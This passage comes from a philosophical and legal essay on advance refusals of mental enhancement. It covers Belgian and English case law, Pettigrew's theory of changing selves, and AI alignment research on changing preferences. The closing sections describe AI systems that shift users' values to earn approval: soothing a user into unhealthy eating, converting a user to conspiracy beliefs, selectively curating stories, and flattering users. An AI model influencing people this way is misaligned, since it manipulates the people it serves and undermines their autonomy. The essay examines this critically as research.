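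During the debate, the opposition member Catherine Fonck proposed letting people set their own time limit. Tillieux (2020), in *Rapport complémentaire*, records that the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, supported the idea. People unsure how their convictions would develop could oblige themselves to reconsider, and others could still choose an unlimited term. This would have been a mild form of self-binding, committing a person to reconsider but not to reach any particular answer.

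Opponents replied that letting people choose a term would cause disputes about expired declarations and make people guess when they might change their minds. One member worried that if some declarations had time limits, people with unlimited ones would wrongly think theirs were final. A supporter of the amendment said that confirming a declaration was as easy as withdrawing one. Laurence Hennuy disagreed, because withdrawal required little formality, while renewal meant repeating the whole procedure. Her point is persuasive in the case of people too frail to manage the paperwork, and the Austrian court later objected to a similar burden.

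Fonck argued that withdrawal is easy only for people who are well, and comes too late for someone left unconscious by a stroke or a road accident. That is true, but a time limit wouldn't help much. A woman who changes her mind in March and has a stroke in April has the same problem whether her declaration lasts five years or forever. Fonck's better argument was that some people fear forgetting they made a declaration. A time limit protects them because the declaration expires even if they forget it.

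The reform's opponents challenged it in the Constitutional Court. *Arrêt n° 26/2022* (Cour constitutionnelle, 2022) records the government's argument that abolishing the time limit was an incidental change because it didn't widen the group of people who could have euthanasia. The challengers disagreed. The same people could sign a declaration as before, but doctors could now act on one that its author had signed twenty years earlier and never looked at again.

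These arguments apply less well to refusals. A patient whose request for euthanasia expires stays alive, but when a person's refusal expires, other people may be free to do what she ruled out, so forgetting to renew it can expose her to what she feared. For Ines, that danger arises only if she loses capacity, because until then nobody may enhance her without her consent.

### A refusal that lapsed with a faith

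A time limit doesn't help when someone changes quickly. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust*, the case about a Jehovah's Witness's supposedly irrevocable refusal of blood, only two years had passed since the patient signed when she needed a transfusion to survive. *Revisiting Advance Decision Making Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005* (Heywood, 2014) recounts that the patient's father asked the court to allow the transfusion, and that her recent engagement to a Muslim was evidence that she had given up the faith behind her refusal. Munby let the doctors give her blood. Her refusal would have been well within its term under either the Austrian or the old Belgian rule.

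According to the summary in *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another*, anyone who claimed that a patient lacked capacity when she signed her refusal had to prove it. But Munby required those who wanted to rely on a refusal to prove that it was still valid. When life was at stake, judges were to examine the evidence with special care and resolve any doubt in favour of keeping the patient alive.

Heywood thinks this was unfair to the patient. Her refusal was recent and thorough, and she had not tried to withdraw it. "What more could the patient have done?" he asks. He suggests that people who doubt a written refusal should have to disprove it. The objection is strong as a general rule, since a relative who dislikes a refusal can nearly always find some reason for doubt. It is weaker in this case. If her refusal rested entirely on her faith and she had left that faith, she may not have cancelled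 the document only because she had forgotten about it.

Poole later came closer to Heywood's position. In Mrs W's case, the hospital trust wanted to give the transfusion, and he required it to show that she had done something clearly inconsistent with her refusal. He warned that courts should not strain to find such inconsistency. Yet some of the evidence he relied on was ambiguous. Besides her words in hospital, he relied on her having made her children her attorneys without telling them to refuse blood, although she knew they were hostile to her religion, and on her request that staff remove a do-not-resuscitate notice from her records.

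A person can want doctors to restart her heart and still not want a transfusion of donated blood. Poole himself accepted that the children's hostility might have discouraged the patient from raising the subject. If judges count silence on such occasions as conduct, anyone who has made an advance refusal under English law would have something like a duty to renew it, which nobody had told her about. She would be wise to repeat the refusal whenever she signs a medical form.

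Munby's reasoning works best when a refusal has a single reason that plainly no longer applies. Mrs W's document gave two reasons, her religious convictions and her wish to avoid the hazards of transfusion. Losing her faith would have removed only the first. She may have been thinking of the hazards when she told the geriatrician that she would accept "clean" blood.

For Ines, the reason would matter just as much. If she refused enhancement because her church forbade it, leaving the church would be good evidence that the refusal had lapsed, but it would be no evidence if she refused because she valued the mind she had. Her behaviour could also be hard to interpret. Paying for her husband's enhancement might show only that she respected his choice. Taking a pill to stay alert on night shifts would go against the wording of her refusal, but she might see the pill as no different from strong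 coffee. But if she got a permanent memory implant and was pleased with it, nobody could sensibly claim that refusing any alteration of her mind was still her fixed decision.

### Giving notice

Ines might also want to guard against withdrawing her refusal during one bad month. She could write that any withdrawal takes effect only a year after she announces it. An English court probably wouldn't enforce this delay, because Poole applied Munby's rule against irrevocable refusals even to a term requiring Mrs W to revoke her document in writing. But a clinic could make everyone who asks for irreversible enhancement wait a year, even without an earlier instruction from Ines.

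A waiting period works only for procedures that are not urgent. The woman in *HE* would have died long before a year's notice ran out. At 70, Ines could usually wait a year for a memory enhancement, but perhaps not for a life-extending treatment if she were already ill.

If Ines says nothing more during the year, her withdrawal could take effect automatically, or the rule could require her to repeat it at the end. Repeating it would be better evidence that her wish has lasted, but she might lose capacity before she can do so. Suppose she announces at 70 that she no longer refuses enhancement and has a severe stroke six months later. If the rule required repetition, her old refusal would stay in force for life, although the last thing she said about it while competent was that she had given it up. It would be more reasonable to let the withdrawal stand unless she had shown signs of returning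 to her earlier view. This would end the refusal without obliging anyone to enhance her.

### Outdated refusals and mistaken acceptances

Nobody knows how often people change their minds about enhancement, but an invented rate can show how outdated refusals accumulate. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of the people who still refuse change their minds for good. The share who have changed after *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 26 per cent after 30 years and 45 per cent after 60. If every refusal stayed in force until its maker revoked it, and nobody got round to revoking, the same percentages of refusals would be out of date. A review every eight years that caught every change would keep the figure below 8 per cent.

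A strict deadline produces the opposite error. Suppose that 5 per cent of the people who still mean their refusal forget to renew it each time it falls due. After seven eight-year terms, about 30 per cent of them would at some point have lost a refusal they still wanted. This is a good reason to send reminders and to let a refusal remain in force when a letter goes unanswered.

Reviews become more dangerous if people can also accept enhancement at them. Suppose that at each ten-yearly review, 2 per cent of people who have not truly changed their minds say yes by mistake or under pressure, for example because they misunderstood the procedure or a relative kept asking. If enhancement is irreversible, nobody can correct this at the next review. After 30 reviews, 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 per cent, of the people who never truly changed their minds would have been enhanced.

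Thirty ten-yearly reviews would take 300 years, so the 45 per cent figure should mainly worry people who expect to live that long. Someone reviewed every ten years from 40 to 90 would face a risk of about 11 per cent. But yearly reviews would reach 45 per cent in thirty years if each carried the same risk. Frequent reviews catch changes of mind sooner but give people more chances to make an irreversible mistake.

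Requiring two separate yeses would greatly reduce mistaken enhancements if the errors were independent. The chance of two mistaken yeses at one review would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500, and only about 1 per cent of people would have been enhanced by mistake after 30 reviews. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. The same son may drive his mother to both appointments, and a misunderstanding left uncorrected in the first conversation will probably remain in the second. If half of those who wrongly said yes once would say it again, 26 per cent would have been enhanced by mistake after 30 reviews. Two conversations a year apart, with different people, would therefore protect people better than two signatures on the same afternoon.

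The safest arrangement would keep the review separate from the offer. A reviewer would ask Ines only whether her refusal still stands. If she mistakenly said no, she would lose the refusal, but her mind would not be altered and she could reinstate the refusal the next day. To be enhanced, she would have to request it herself and go through the usual consent process and waiting period.

### Can a refusal last too long?

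If enhancement is always on offer, a person who doesn't want it has to keep refusing, while accepting once is enough to change her for good. The 45 per cent figure illustrates the problem. Someone who takes it seriously might decide to refuse once and make the refusal permanent.

But a single moment of weakness is also enough to sign a permanent refusal. Ines might sign one at 30 because a news story frightened her or because she was in love with someone who despised enhancement. She would then have avoided the risk of one irreversible mistake by making another. It makes more sense to be wary of any step she can't undo, whether it favours enhancement or refusal. An ordinary refusal is not such a step, because she can drop it later.

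The philosopher William MacAskill raises a wider concern about permanent choices in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. He argues that people will probably become able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and so control the values of their future selves. A religious zealot might make himself permanently certain that his religion is true. Death has always limited how long anyone's values could last, but people who stopped ageing could keep theirs indefinitely. MacAskill isn't very confident that this will happen, but he thinks it likely enough to make steering such developments very valuable.

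His argument counts against some enhancements at least as much as against refusals. If Ines bound herself permanently at 30, she could still come to want enhancement at 70, though she could not act on that wish. The zealot, by altering his mind, would have lost even the freedom to form new values. By refusing all mental alteration, Ines would protect herself from having her values fixed in this way.

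But MacAskill's point about death does apply to her refusal. At present, a decision made at 30 can bind someone for at most the rest of an ordinary life. He also imagines institutions run by AGI (AI as capable as people across the board) that enforce a constitution indefinitely and use stored copies of the original system to check that later ones remain faithful to it. If a similar system enforced a permanent refusal on someone who lived for centuries, she would spend most of that time bound by her views at 30. The longer people expect to live, the more important it is that they can revoke what they sign.

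Making enhancement temporary by default would not remove the need for any of this, because it would not protect a person from a change in her values. It would work like the safeguard on some computers that restores the old screen resolution after a few seconds unless the user confirms the new one. If her screen has gone blank, she can't see the button to confirm, so the old setting returns. Similarly, a person whose enhancement gave her headaches or poor sleep could let it wear off by not renewing it. But if it had changed her values, she would be glad to renew it. To guard against that, she would have to decide after the effect had worn off, as in the trial with the implant that Ines and her doctors could have agreed on.

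### Forty years of silence

In case C, Ines has said nothing about her refusal for forty years. Someone can read her the page when she is 70 and ask whether she still means it. If she doesn't reply, the refusal should stay in force, because keeping it hardly burdens her. If she ever wants enhancement, she can withdraw the refusal when she asks for it.

Suppose nobody asks her, and she develops dementia at 80. At the invented rate of 1 per cent a year, about 40 per cent of people like her would have changed their minds by then. If half of those had said so, about three-quarters of the people who stayed silent would still agree with what they signed. If people mostly change without noticing, fewer would have spoken up, and the share who still agreed would be closer to 60 per cent. Her silence is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that she still refuses. It would be stronger evidence if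 she had read a reminder every ten years and let the refusal stand each time.

If Austria's rule covered enhancement, her refusal would have stopped being binding when she was 38. She would have had to renew it six times, most recently at 78, to keep it in force until her illness. In England it could still bind her doctors after fifty years, subject to the exceptions for inconsistent conduct and unforeseen circumstances.

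A refusal that Ines confirmed at 78, after someone had explained the new treatments to her, should count for much more than one she last looked at in her thirties. For the older refusal, the right default depends on what her doctors propose. If they want to give her a sharper memory than she ever had, they should leave the refusal in force, since she has never asked for such a thing and they would only be guessing that she now wants it. If they can reverse her dementia, following the refusal could deprive her of the rest of her competent life. An instruction she has not confirmed for fifty years is too weak to settle that decision alone, so they should treat it as evidence of what she would want, along with what her family and friends remember. If they treat her, they should only restore her ability to decide, and then read her the refusal.

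## Can the wishes of different selves be weighed against each other?

Under the options considered so far, only one of Ines's selves decides what happens to her, because the refusal she signed at 30 is either binding or not. Another option is to give several of her selves a share in the decision.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) develops this idea for choices that may change what people value. Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends more than he valued time with a child, but becoming a parent might reverse that. In ordinary decision theory, people choose according to their beliefs and values, which gives no answer when their values before and after the choice differ.

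Pettigrew rejects three simpler answers. If people choose by the values they will hold when the consequences arrive, they give too little weight to what they care about now. If they choose only by the values they would like to have, that preference can override everything else they want. The idea that one set of values is correct for everybody requires an implausibly strong claim about the nature of value. He proposes instead that a person think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing on the group's behalf. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) adds that the present self holds this power for a while and then passes it to the next.

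Each self gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much she values it. The self who is deciding also gives every self a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The value of an outcome to the group is then

V = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first self's utility for that outcome and α₁ is her weight. If the person isn't sure what will happen, she works out V for each possibility, multiplies it by how likely she now thinks that possibility is, and adds up the results.

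Pettigrew averages the selves' values but not their beliefs. Someone who decides for a group can use her own beliefs, provided she has taken account of what the others know, because everyone wants to get the facts right. But the members don't all want the same outcomes, so they could complain if she used only her own values.

Part of his case for averaging is that any other method would depart further than necessary from what the selves think. Suppose three selves value an outcome at 2, 7 and 9. If the group's value were 10, lowering it to 9 would bring it closer to all three, so none of them could object. The same reasoning rules out anything below 2, and every number from 2 to 9 is a weighted average for some choice of weights. But the argument doesn't determine the weights, so a person could give her present self a weight of 1 and her other selves 0, and the result would still be an average.

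### Ines at 30, 70 and 90

Suppose Ines is considering a permanent enhancement at 70, and her selves at three ages value the two outcomes as follows, on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

| | Being enhanced | Staying unenhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ines at 30 | 2 | 9 |
| Ines at 70 | 7 | 4 |
| Ines at 90 | 9 | 5 |
| **Average with equal weights** | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **Average with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3** | 6.6 | 5.3 |
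| **Average with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2** | 4.9 | 6.7 |

Equal weights produce a tie. Pettigrew favours giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the one deciding. At 70, Ines might therefore give 0.5 to her present self, 0.3 to her self at 90 and 0.2 to her self at 30, which favours enhancement. By the same rule, at 30 she might have given 0.5 to her present self, 0.3 to her self at 70 and 0.2 to her self at 90, which favours refusal. Averaging by this rule therefore leaves her earlier and later selves in disagreement.

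The table also includes two different women of 90: one has lived with enhancement for twenty years and gives it a 9, and the other has never been enhanced and gives the unenhanced life a 5. Each judges only the life that produced her, so an outcome gains value by producing someone who likes it. If the procedure also made Ines slightly easier to please, so that at 90 she gave her life a 10 instead of a 9, that alone would break the tie. For the same reason, her contentment after the implant in case E was poor evidence.

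A very long life makes this worse. Suppose that enhancement lets Ines live to 290 instead of dying in her nineties. If we count one self every twenty years from 90 onwards, each of whom gives enhancement a 9, the enhanced life has thirteen selves and the unenhanced life three. With equal weights within each life, enhancement wins by 8.3 to 6. The woman of 30 has a third of the weight in the score for the life she wants, but only a thirteenth in the score for the life she dreads. An earlier draft, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2017), avoids the difficulty by assuming for simplicity that every possible life contains the same number of moments.

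Ines could cap the later selves' combined share of the weight. If the self at 30 always had half the weight and the others divided the rest equally, refusal would win by about 6.8 to 5.4, and it would still win if she lived for a thousand years. But if the self at 30 had a quarter of the weight, enhancement would win by 7.1 to 5.6. The theory gives her no reason to prefer a half to a quarter.

### Where the numbers come from

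In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects mainly to this freedom. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can irrevocably sign away a tenth of his future pension to effective charities. He would like to sign, but he knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Whether the average favours signing depends on the weights he gives his different selves, and rationality requires only that these add up to one. Pettigrew's further advice, to favour the selves closest to the present one, supports signing. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity when she retires. The same advice would have her commit the money to portraits, although she could reasonably think that her later values are morally better and deserve more weight.

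As Burri says, Pettigrew can allow for this, because people may consider moral quality when they set their weights. That seems harmless when Fernanda is judging her own values, but Tobia's experiment suggests that it is riskier when a doctor or relative sets the weights for somebody else. Burri still recommends the book to people who want practical guidance, because she doubts that decision theory can do much better.

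Even if everybody agreed on the weights, every self's utilities would have to be on the same scale. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature, which we can measure equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we doubled Ines's numbers at 30, from 2 and 9 to 4 and 18, they would describe her preferences just as accurately. But with equal weights, staying unenhanced would then win 9 to 6.7 instead of tying.

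Pettigrew measures how strongly someone prefers one thing to another by the gambles she would accept, a method Randell (2023) explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*. Suppose a woman gives her best outcome 10 and her worst 0. If she would be equally happy with a third outcome for certain or with a 75 per cent chance of the best and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome is worth 7.5 to her. Randell objects that the method goes wrong when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineers wouldn't value a climb in the same way without the danger, and a teacher who might have become as jaded as her colleagues can be proud that she didn't. Ines might value an unenhanced old age partly because she would face it unprotected, and the gambles she would accept might then be a poor guide to how much she valued it.

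Gambles also measure each self's wishes only on her own scale. Pettigrew discusses a "zero-one rule", which gives every self 0 for her worst outcome and 1 for her best. With only two outcomes, this is the same as a vote, so a self who could hardly bear to be enhanced would count for no more than one who slightly preferred it. People do compare their feelings at different ages. At 70, Ines may remember feeling more strongly about her refusal at 30 than she now feels about anything. But many people misremember their past wishes about treatment, and she can't use memory to compare her feelings at 70 with those she will have at 90.

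The answer can also depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines adopting a girl called Sophie, who may be an introvert or an extrovert, and supposes that his later selves would strongly prefer whichever temperament they had come to expect. When he treats adoption as a single outcome, it scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When he treats the introverted and extroverted Sophies as separate outcomes, adoption scores 0. The probabilities here are odd, because they allow him to be certain that Sophie is an extrovert and still be wrong half the time. With probabilities that fit his evidence, both calculations give 2, but he argues that the two methods can still disagree in other cases. He recommends describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about, which is difficult for people who don't yet know what they will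 care about.

### Do abandoned preferences count?

The wishes of Ines's earlier self affect the result only if they are given a weight above zero. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange for someone to decide what to do for himself partly because of what he wanted ten years ago. Parfit once wanted above all to be a poet, and the philosopher Richard Hare wanted as a small boy to drive trains. Neither man seems to have had any reason to act on those wishes once he had lost them.

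Pettigrew thinks such examples leave out the cases in which past wishes matter. He describes Blandine, who for years wanted to express emotion through music. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and she worked hard at school so that she could support herself as a musician. Then she lost interest in music and became fascinated by particle physics. Later, friends invite her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place to study physics, which she owes to that schoolwork. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her earlier wish to be a musician. He compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother put aside painting and country walks to teach her, and wanted her to go to university. If Roshni were almost equally inclined to go or not to go, few people would criticise her for letting her grandmother's wish decide the matter.

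Pettigrew also argues for a "Beneficiary Principle", under which a self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves has a duty to give their preferences some weight, and more weight if the sacrifice was greater. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to similar principles by arguing that you can't throw a book into somebody's house and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that the recipient of a benefit might have an obligation even if nobody may enforce it. His principle also excludes favours done to create a debt. If a man listens to a woman's troubles in the hope of a romance, he has made an investment rather than a sacrifice, so she has no duty to consider his wishes.

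Ines's refusal would have little claim on her by this standard, because signing a form at 30 required almost no sacrifice. She might owe her younger self more if she had turned down a career that required enhancement and spent years training her unaided memory, and if she still benefited from that at 70. But if she did all this to make sure she would stay unenhanced, she was hoping for a return, so it would not count as a sacrifice. Pettigrew accepts the same consequence for Roshni's grandmother, who made a sacrifice if she wanted Roshni to be able to go to university, but not if her aim was for Roshni to go. The principle therefore gives the least support to past selves who tried hardest to control the future.

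The comparison between Blandine and Roshni is also open to question, because Roshni's grandmother died still wanting her to study, whereas Blandine gave up her own ambition. Pettigrew answers that Blandine's past selves never gave it up, because each ceased to exist still wanting to be a musician. This will persuade only people who already think of a person as a series of selves. If there is just one Blandine, she has changed her mind and is not ignoring anyone else's wishes.

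Philosophers disagree even about whether we owe anything to the preferences of the dead. Pettigrew holds that you benefit someone by bringing the world closer to what she permissibly valued, so a gift to her favourite charity benefits her even if she never hears about it. Honouring the wishes of the dead also helps the living, because people who trust others to carry on can put effort into projects that will outlast them. Another reason to honour those wishes is that earlier generations may have been right about something we have forgotten.

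On the other side, nothing we do now can change how a dead person's life felt to her. Trust benefits the living, so it gives us no reason to keep a promise to the dead if nobody would ever find out we had broken it. If past people were right about something, we should study their arguments, but that doesn't give their wishes any weight of their own. Many of them wanted laws against homosexuality, and hardly anyone now thinks their numbers count in favour of such laws. Pettigrew can exclude those wishes as impermissible, but then the living decide which of the dead's wishes count. The dead also can't reconsider, and we normally give less weight to a living person's opinion if she refuses to look at new evidence.

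Ines is in a better position than Roshni because Ines may remember why she refused. Suppose she believed at 30 that enhancement would make her cold, and her friends' experience has since convinced her that it doesn't. She has already taken the old belief into account, so giving the refusal extra weight would count that belief twice. This argument doesn't apply if her refusal rested on a value instead of a prediction.

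### Weighing and the right to refuse

Suppose Ines still refuses enhancement at 70, but her doctors are sure she would be delighted with it at 90. If they gave the later self enough weight, the average of the two selves' wishes would favour enhancing her against her will. English law doesn't allow this while she is competent. A right to refuse would be worth little if doctors could override it whenever they expected a large enough benefit.

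Pettigrew's theory is about how a person should choose for herself, and it leaves the choice and the weights to her present self. It doesn't require doctors to weigh the wishes of a patient's different selves. Ines can consider what all her selves want before she answers her doctors, but they must then act on her answer rather than do their own weighing.

Pettigrew extends his theory of averaging to influence by other people in a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the person approves of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein object that this test often gives the wrong answer when the nudge changed the person's values, because the nudge itself produced the approval. Pettigrew takes up their objection and looks to his theory for a better test. An average that included the earlier self would at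 least include her objection, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give it.

The same difficulty arises if Ines has lost capacity, because whoever sets the weights for her effectively decides the case. A doctor who wanted to treat her could give her earlier self, who signed the refusal, a weight of 0.2, while one who wanted to respect the refusal could give that self 0.7, and each could present the decision as the result of a calculation.

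### Which self should an AI serve?

Designers of an AI system meant to satisfy its user face the same problem, and may settle it without noticing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. So far, this is a small Ulysses contract. But suppose the AI has also learned in training that soothing users' worries about health leaves them more satisfied than continuing to encourage good habits. It soothes Alice, and she ends up truly content with a diet that would once have horrified her.

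Researchers usually model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process. The AI acts in a series of steps, each action may change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function gives every step a score. The AI learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" that the person might be in. A cognitive state, written θ, includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their "dynamic reward" model has five parts:

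- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, the probability that an action taken in a given situation will lead to each new state of the world and of the person
- R_θ, the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ

An action can change both the world and the standard by which a person judges it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Somebody must then choose which of those reward functions count. If one policy is best by all of them, the designers don't have to make that choice.

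One example is Bob, whose AI can turn him into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now scores this at −100, but once converted he would score each further exposure at 100. An AI that adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because his later scores then outweigh the first −100.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with its own answer to whose scores should count.

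| Notion | Whose judgment counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time Reward | Each self, for her own moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final Reward | The last self, for everything that happened | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial Reward | The first self, for everything that follows | The AI holds the person to old values and may make her later selves miserable |
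| Natural Shifts Reward | The selves she would probably have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that course and may still push her off it |
| Constrained RT Reward | Each self, for her own moment, provided that the AI doesn't alter how her preferences develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic Reward | The present self, for the next step only | The AI can't plan and still influences her when this pays at once |
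| Privileged Reward | One self, real or ideal, whom the designers consider correct | Somebody has to pick her, and serving her values may lead the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Inaction may be the only policy that none of them would reject |

Some existing systems resemble notions in the table. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to Real-time Reward, since a click records what the user wants at that moment. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. This is closer to Final Reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this could explain why chatbots flatter their users.

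Under Real-time Reward, the danger grows as the AI plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. An enhancement that permanently altered Ines's values could be such a case. She might object bitterly for a year, but an AI planning over fifty years would weigh that year against forty-nine years of approval.

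Planning only one step ahead, as in Myopic Reward, removes some forms of influence but encourages others. Clickbait attracts a user immediately and reduces her trust in the system only later, so a recommender that plans one step ahead would show it, while one that plans further ahead might not.

Initial Reward would hold Ines to what she valued at 30, and if her values drifted, the AI might have a reason to steer her back. That seems to suit someone who wants an AI to keep her refusal, but Initial Reward doesn't always preserve the values it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's recollection of wanting to be a poet into the story of Derek, who has the same ambition but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his first wish would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then score every moment of it at −10. Privileged Reward can fail in the same way even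 if the designers have chosen the right values.

Natural Shifts Reward is the closest of the eight to Pettigrew's proposal. It averages the scores of different selves, weighting each self at a given time by the probability that the person would have become that self by then if the AI had done nothing. This answers Burri's complaint that the weights are arbitrary, but people can develop worse values without an AI's influence too. And if an AI had advised Ines since she was 30, nobody could know who she would have been at 70 without it. Constrained RT (real-time) Reward depends on the same unknown comparison and is stricter, because the AI must not alter the course of the person's preferences at all. An AI therapist could hardly work under that rule, since its purpose is to change people.

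Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD to allow influence when it is plainly welcome. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which a policy has if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, the AI chooses one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. Ines at 30 rates enhancement at 2 and staying as she is at 9, so her 30-year-old self would block enhancement, whatever her later selves thought.

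That veto is closer to a right than a share in an average would be. But ParetoUD gives a veto to everyone Ines might become, including selves who will never exist, and any of them could block what she competently asks for at 70. ParetoUD also protects her refusal only because inaction leaves her unenhanced. If she already had an implant that renewed itself unless the AI switched it off, inaction would keep her enhanced, and any self who liked the implant could stop the AI from switching it off.

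The examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how each action would change the person, which no real system does. They conclude that designers will have to choose between systems that do very little and systems that rely on contested judgments about acceptable influence. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

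Their model also has a limitation, which they acknowledge. A person in it can give a low score to an action that would change her, but she can't score the change from one cognitive state to another. This matters for Ines because she objected to the change itself when she refused any alteration of her mind. She might expect the altered woman to be happier, better informed and glad of what had happened, and still not want to become her. Designers could extend the model to let her score the change directly, but the altered Ines would presumably score the same change highly, and the designers would again have to decide which of the two to believe.

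## How should an AI act on the wishes of someone who changes?

When Ines asks for enhancement at 70, her request ends the refusal she signed at 30. Suppose an AI system has kept the refusal all that time, advises her every day and deals with her doctors for her, so it hears the request first. It has no right to overrule her, but it could pass the request on at once, question her about it or suggest that she wait. The best course depends partly on how she came to change her mind.

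### A change of mind or a stray answer?

People often answer the same question differently on different days without having changed their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with moral choices. Participants were given eight facts about each of two imaginary kidney patients, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add and how much they used to drink. They then chose which patient should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 of these choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

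On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. People who considered more facts were less consistent, as were, to a smaller degree, people who took longer to answer. Many of the reversals were therefore probably close calls. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without any change in their values.

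Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session and checked how often each person's models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Models based on 60 answers are imprecise and would differ a little even if the person hadn't changed, but imprecision alone doesn't explain why agreement fell with time.

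Some participants came to rely increasingly on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they really thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. An AI should follow their later choices in the first case and their earlier ones in the second, but their choices would look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices.

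Inconsistent people were also harder for AI models to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, an old language model that the researchers trained on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 did worse than the personal networks for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable because no model can predict a random answer. But in three of four tests, the errors for the least stable group also increased with the number of questions since training.

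The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions, and most people's values change little in two weeks. The study is therefore better evidence of the noise in people's answers than of how much they change in forty years. Even so, a single yes from Ines could be noise, and her AI could check by asking again on other days. If one answer in five were a slip, a woman who still meant no would have only a 1 in 125 chance of saying yes three times in a row, provided that the slips were independent, which they would not be if the AI asked the same leading question each time.

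### When the AI helped to cause the change

The wording of a question can shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. They also cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. The experiment doesn't show that software can go further and give someone a new conviction about altering the human mind. But it only changed what people saw on Facebook, while Ines's AI has talked with her for forty years.

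Suppose that when she was in her fifties, the AI noticed that she enjoyed stories about enhanced people who were doing well, and kept finding her more. It never recommended enhancement or told her anything false. By 70 she has read hundreds of these stories and very few about regret. Her request is sincere, she is competent, and she might well thank the AI if she learned how it had chosen her reading.

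Her thanks would satisfy Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test, which a nudge passes if the person nudged approves of it afterwards. The test seems right for a government that puts the flu jab at the top of a list of options. But the government's manipulation of a man into adopting a child, in Pettigrew's example, passes it too.

His approval proves little because the manipulation produced it, and learning the facts afterwards doesn't change that. So if Ines's AI explained its influence to her only when she was 70, and she approved, her approval would not show that the influence had been acceptable.

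Requiring the earlier self's approval would be too strict. Pettigrew points out that many people who go through a transformative experience would then not count as autonomous, since they didn't endorse their new preferences beforehand. A man who was set against having children, and who changed his mind openly after years of looking after his nephews, would fail this test along with the man whose government manipulated him. Both men started with the same objection and ended up loving a child, so they differ only in how they changed. An AI therefore has to examine its own methods to tell whether it has respected Ines.

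One way to do this is to ask whether the influence would have worked if she had known about it at the time. A good argument usually still persuades someone who knows it is an argument, whereas subliminal messages depend on going unnoticed. The happy stories fall somewhere in between, because they would probably have moved Ines less if the AI had mentioned that it was leaving out the unhappy ones.

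### What should the AI aim for?

Developers usually train AI systems to satisfy the preferences people express, as if these were fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers the simple improvement of satisfying the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. If Ines refused enhancement only because she thought it made people cold, and good evidence shows that it doesn't, her AI can treat her new wish as better informed. But if her values changed without her learning any new fact, neither wish is better informed.

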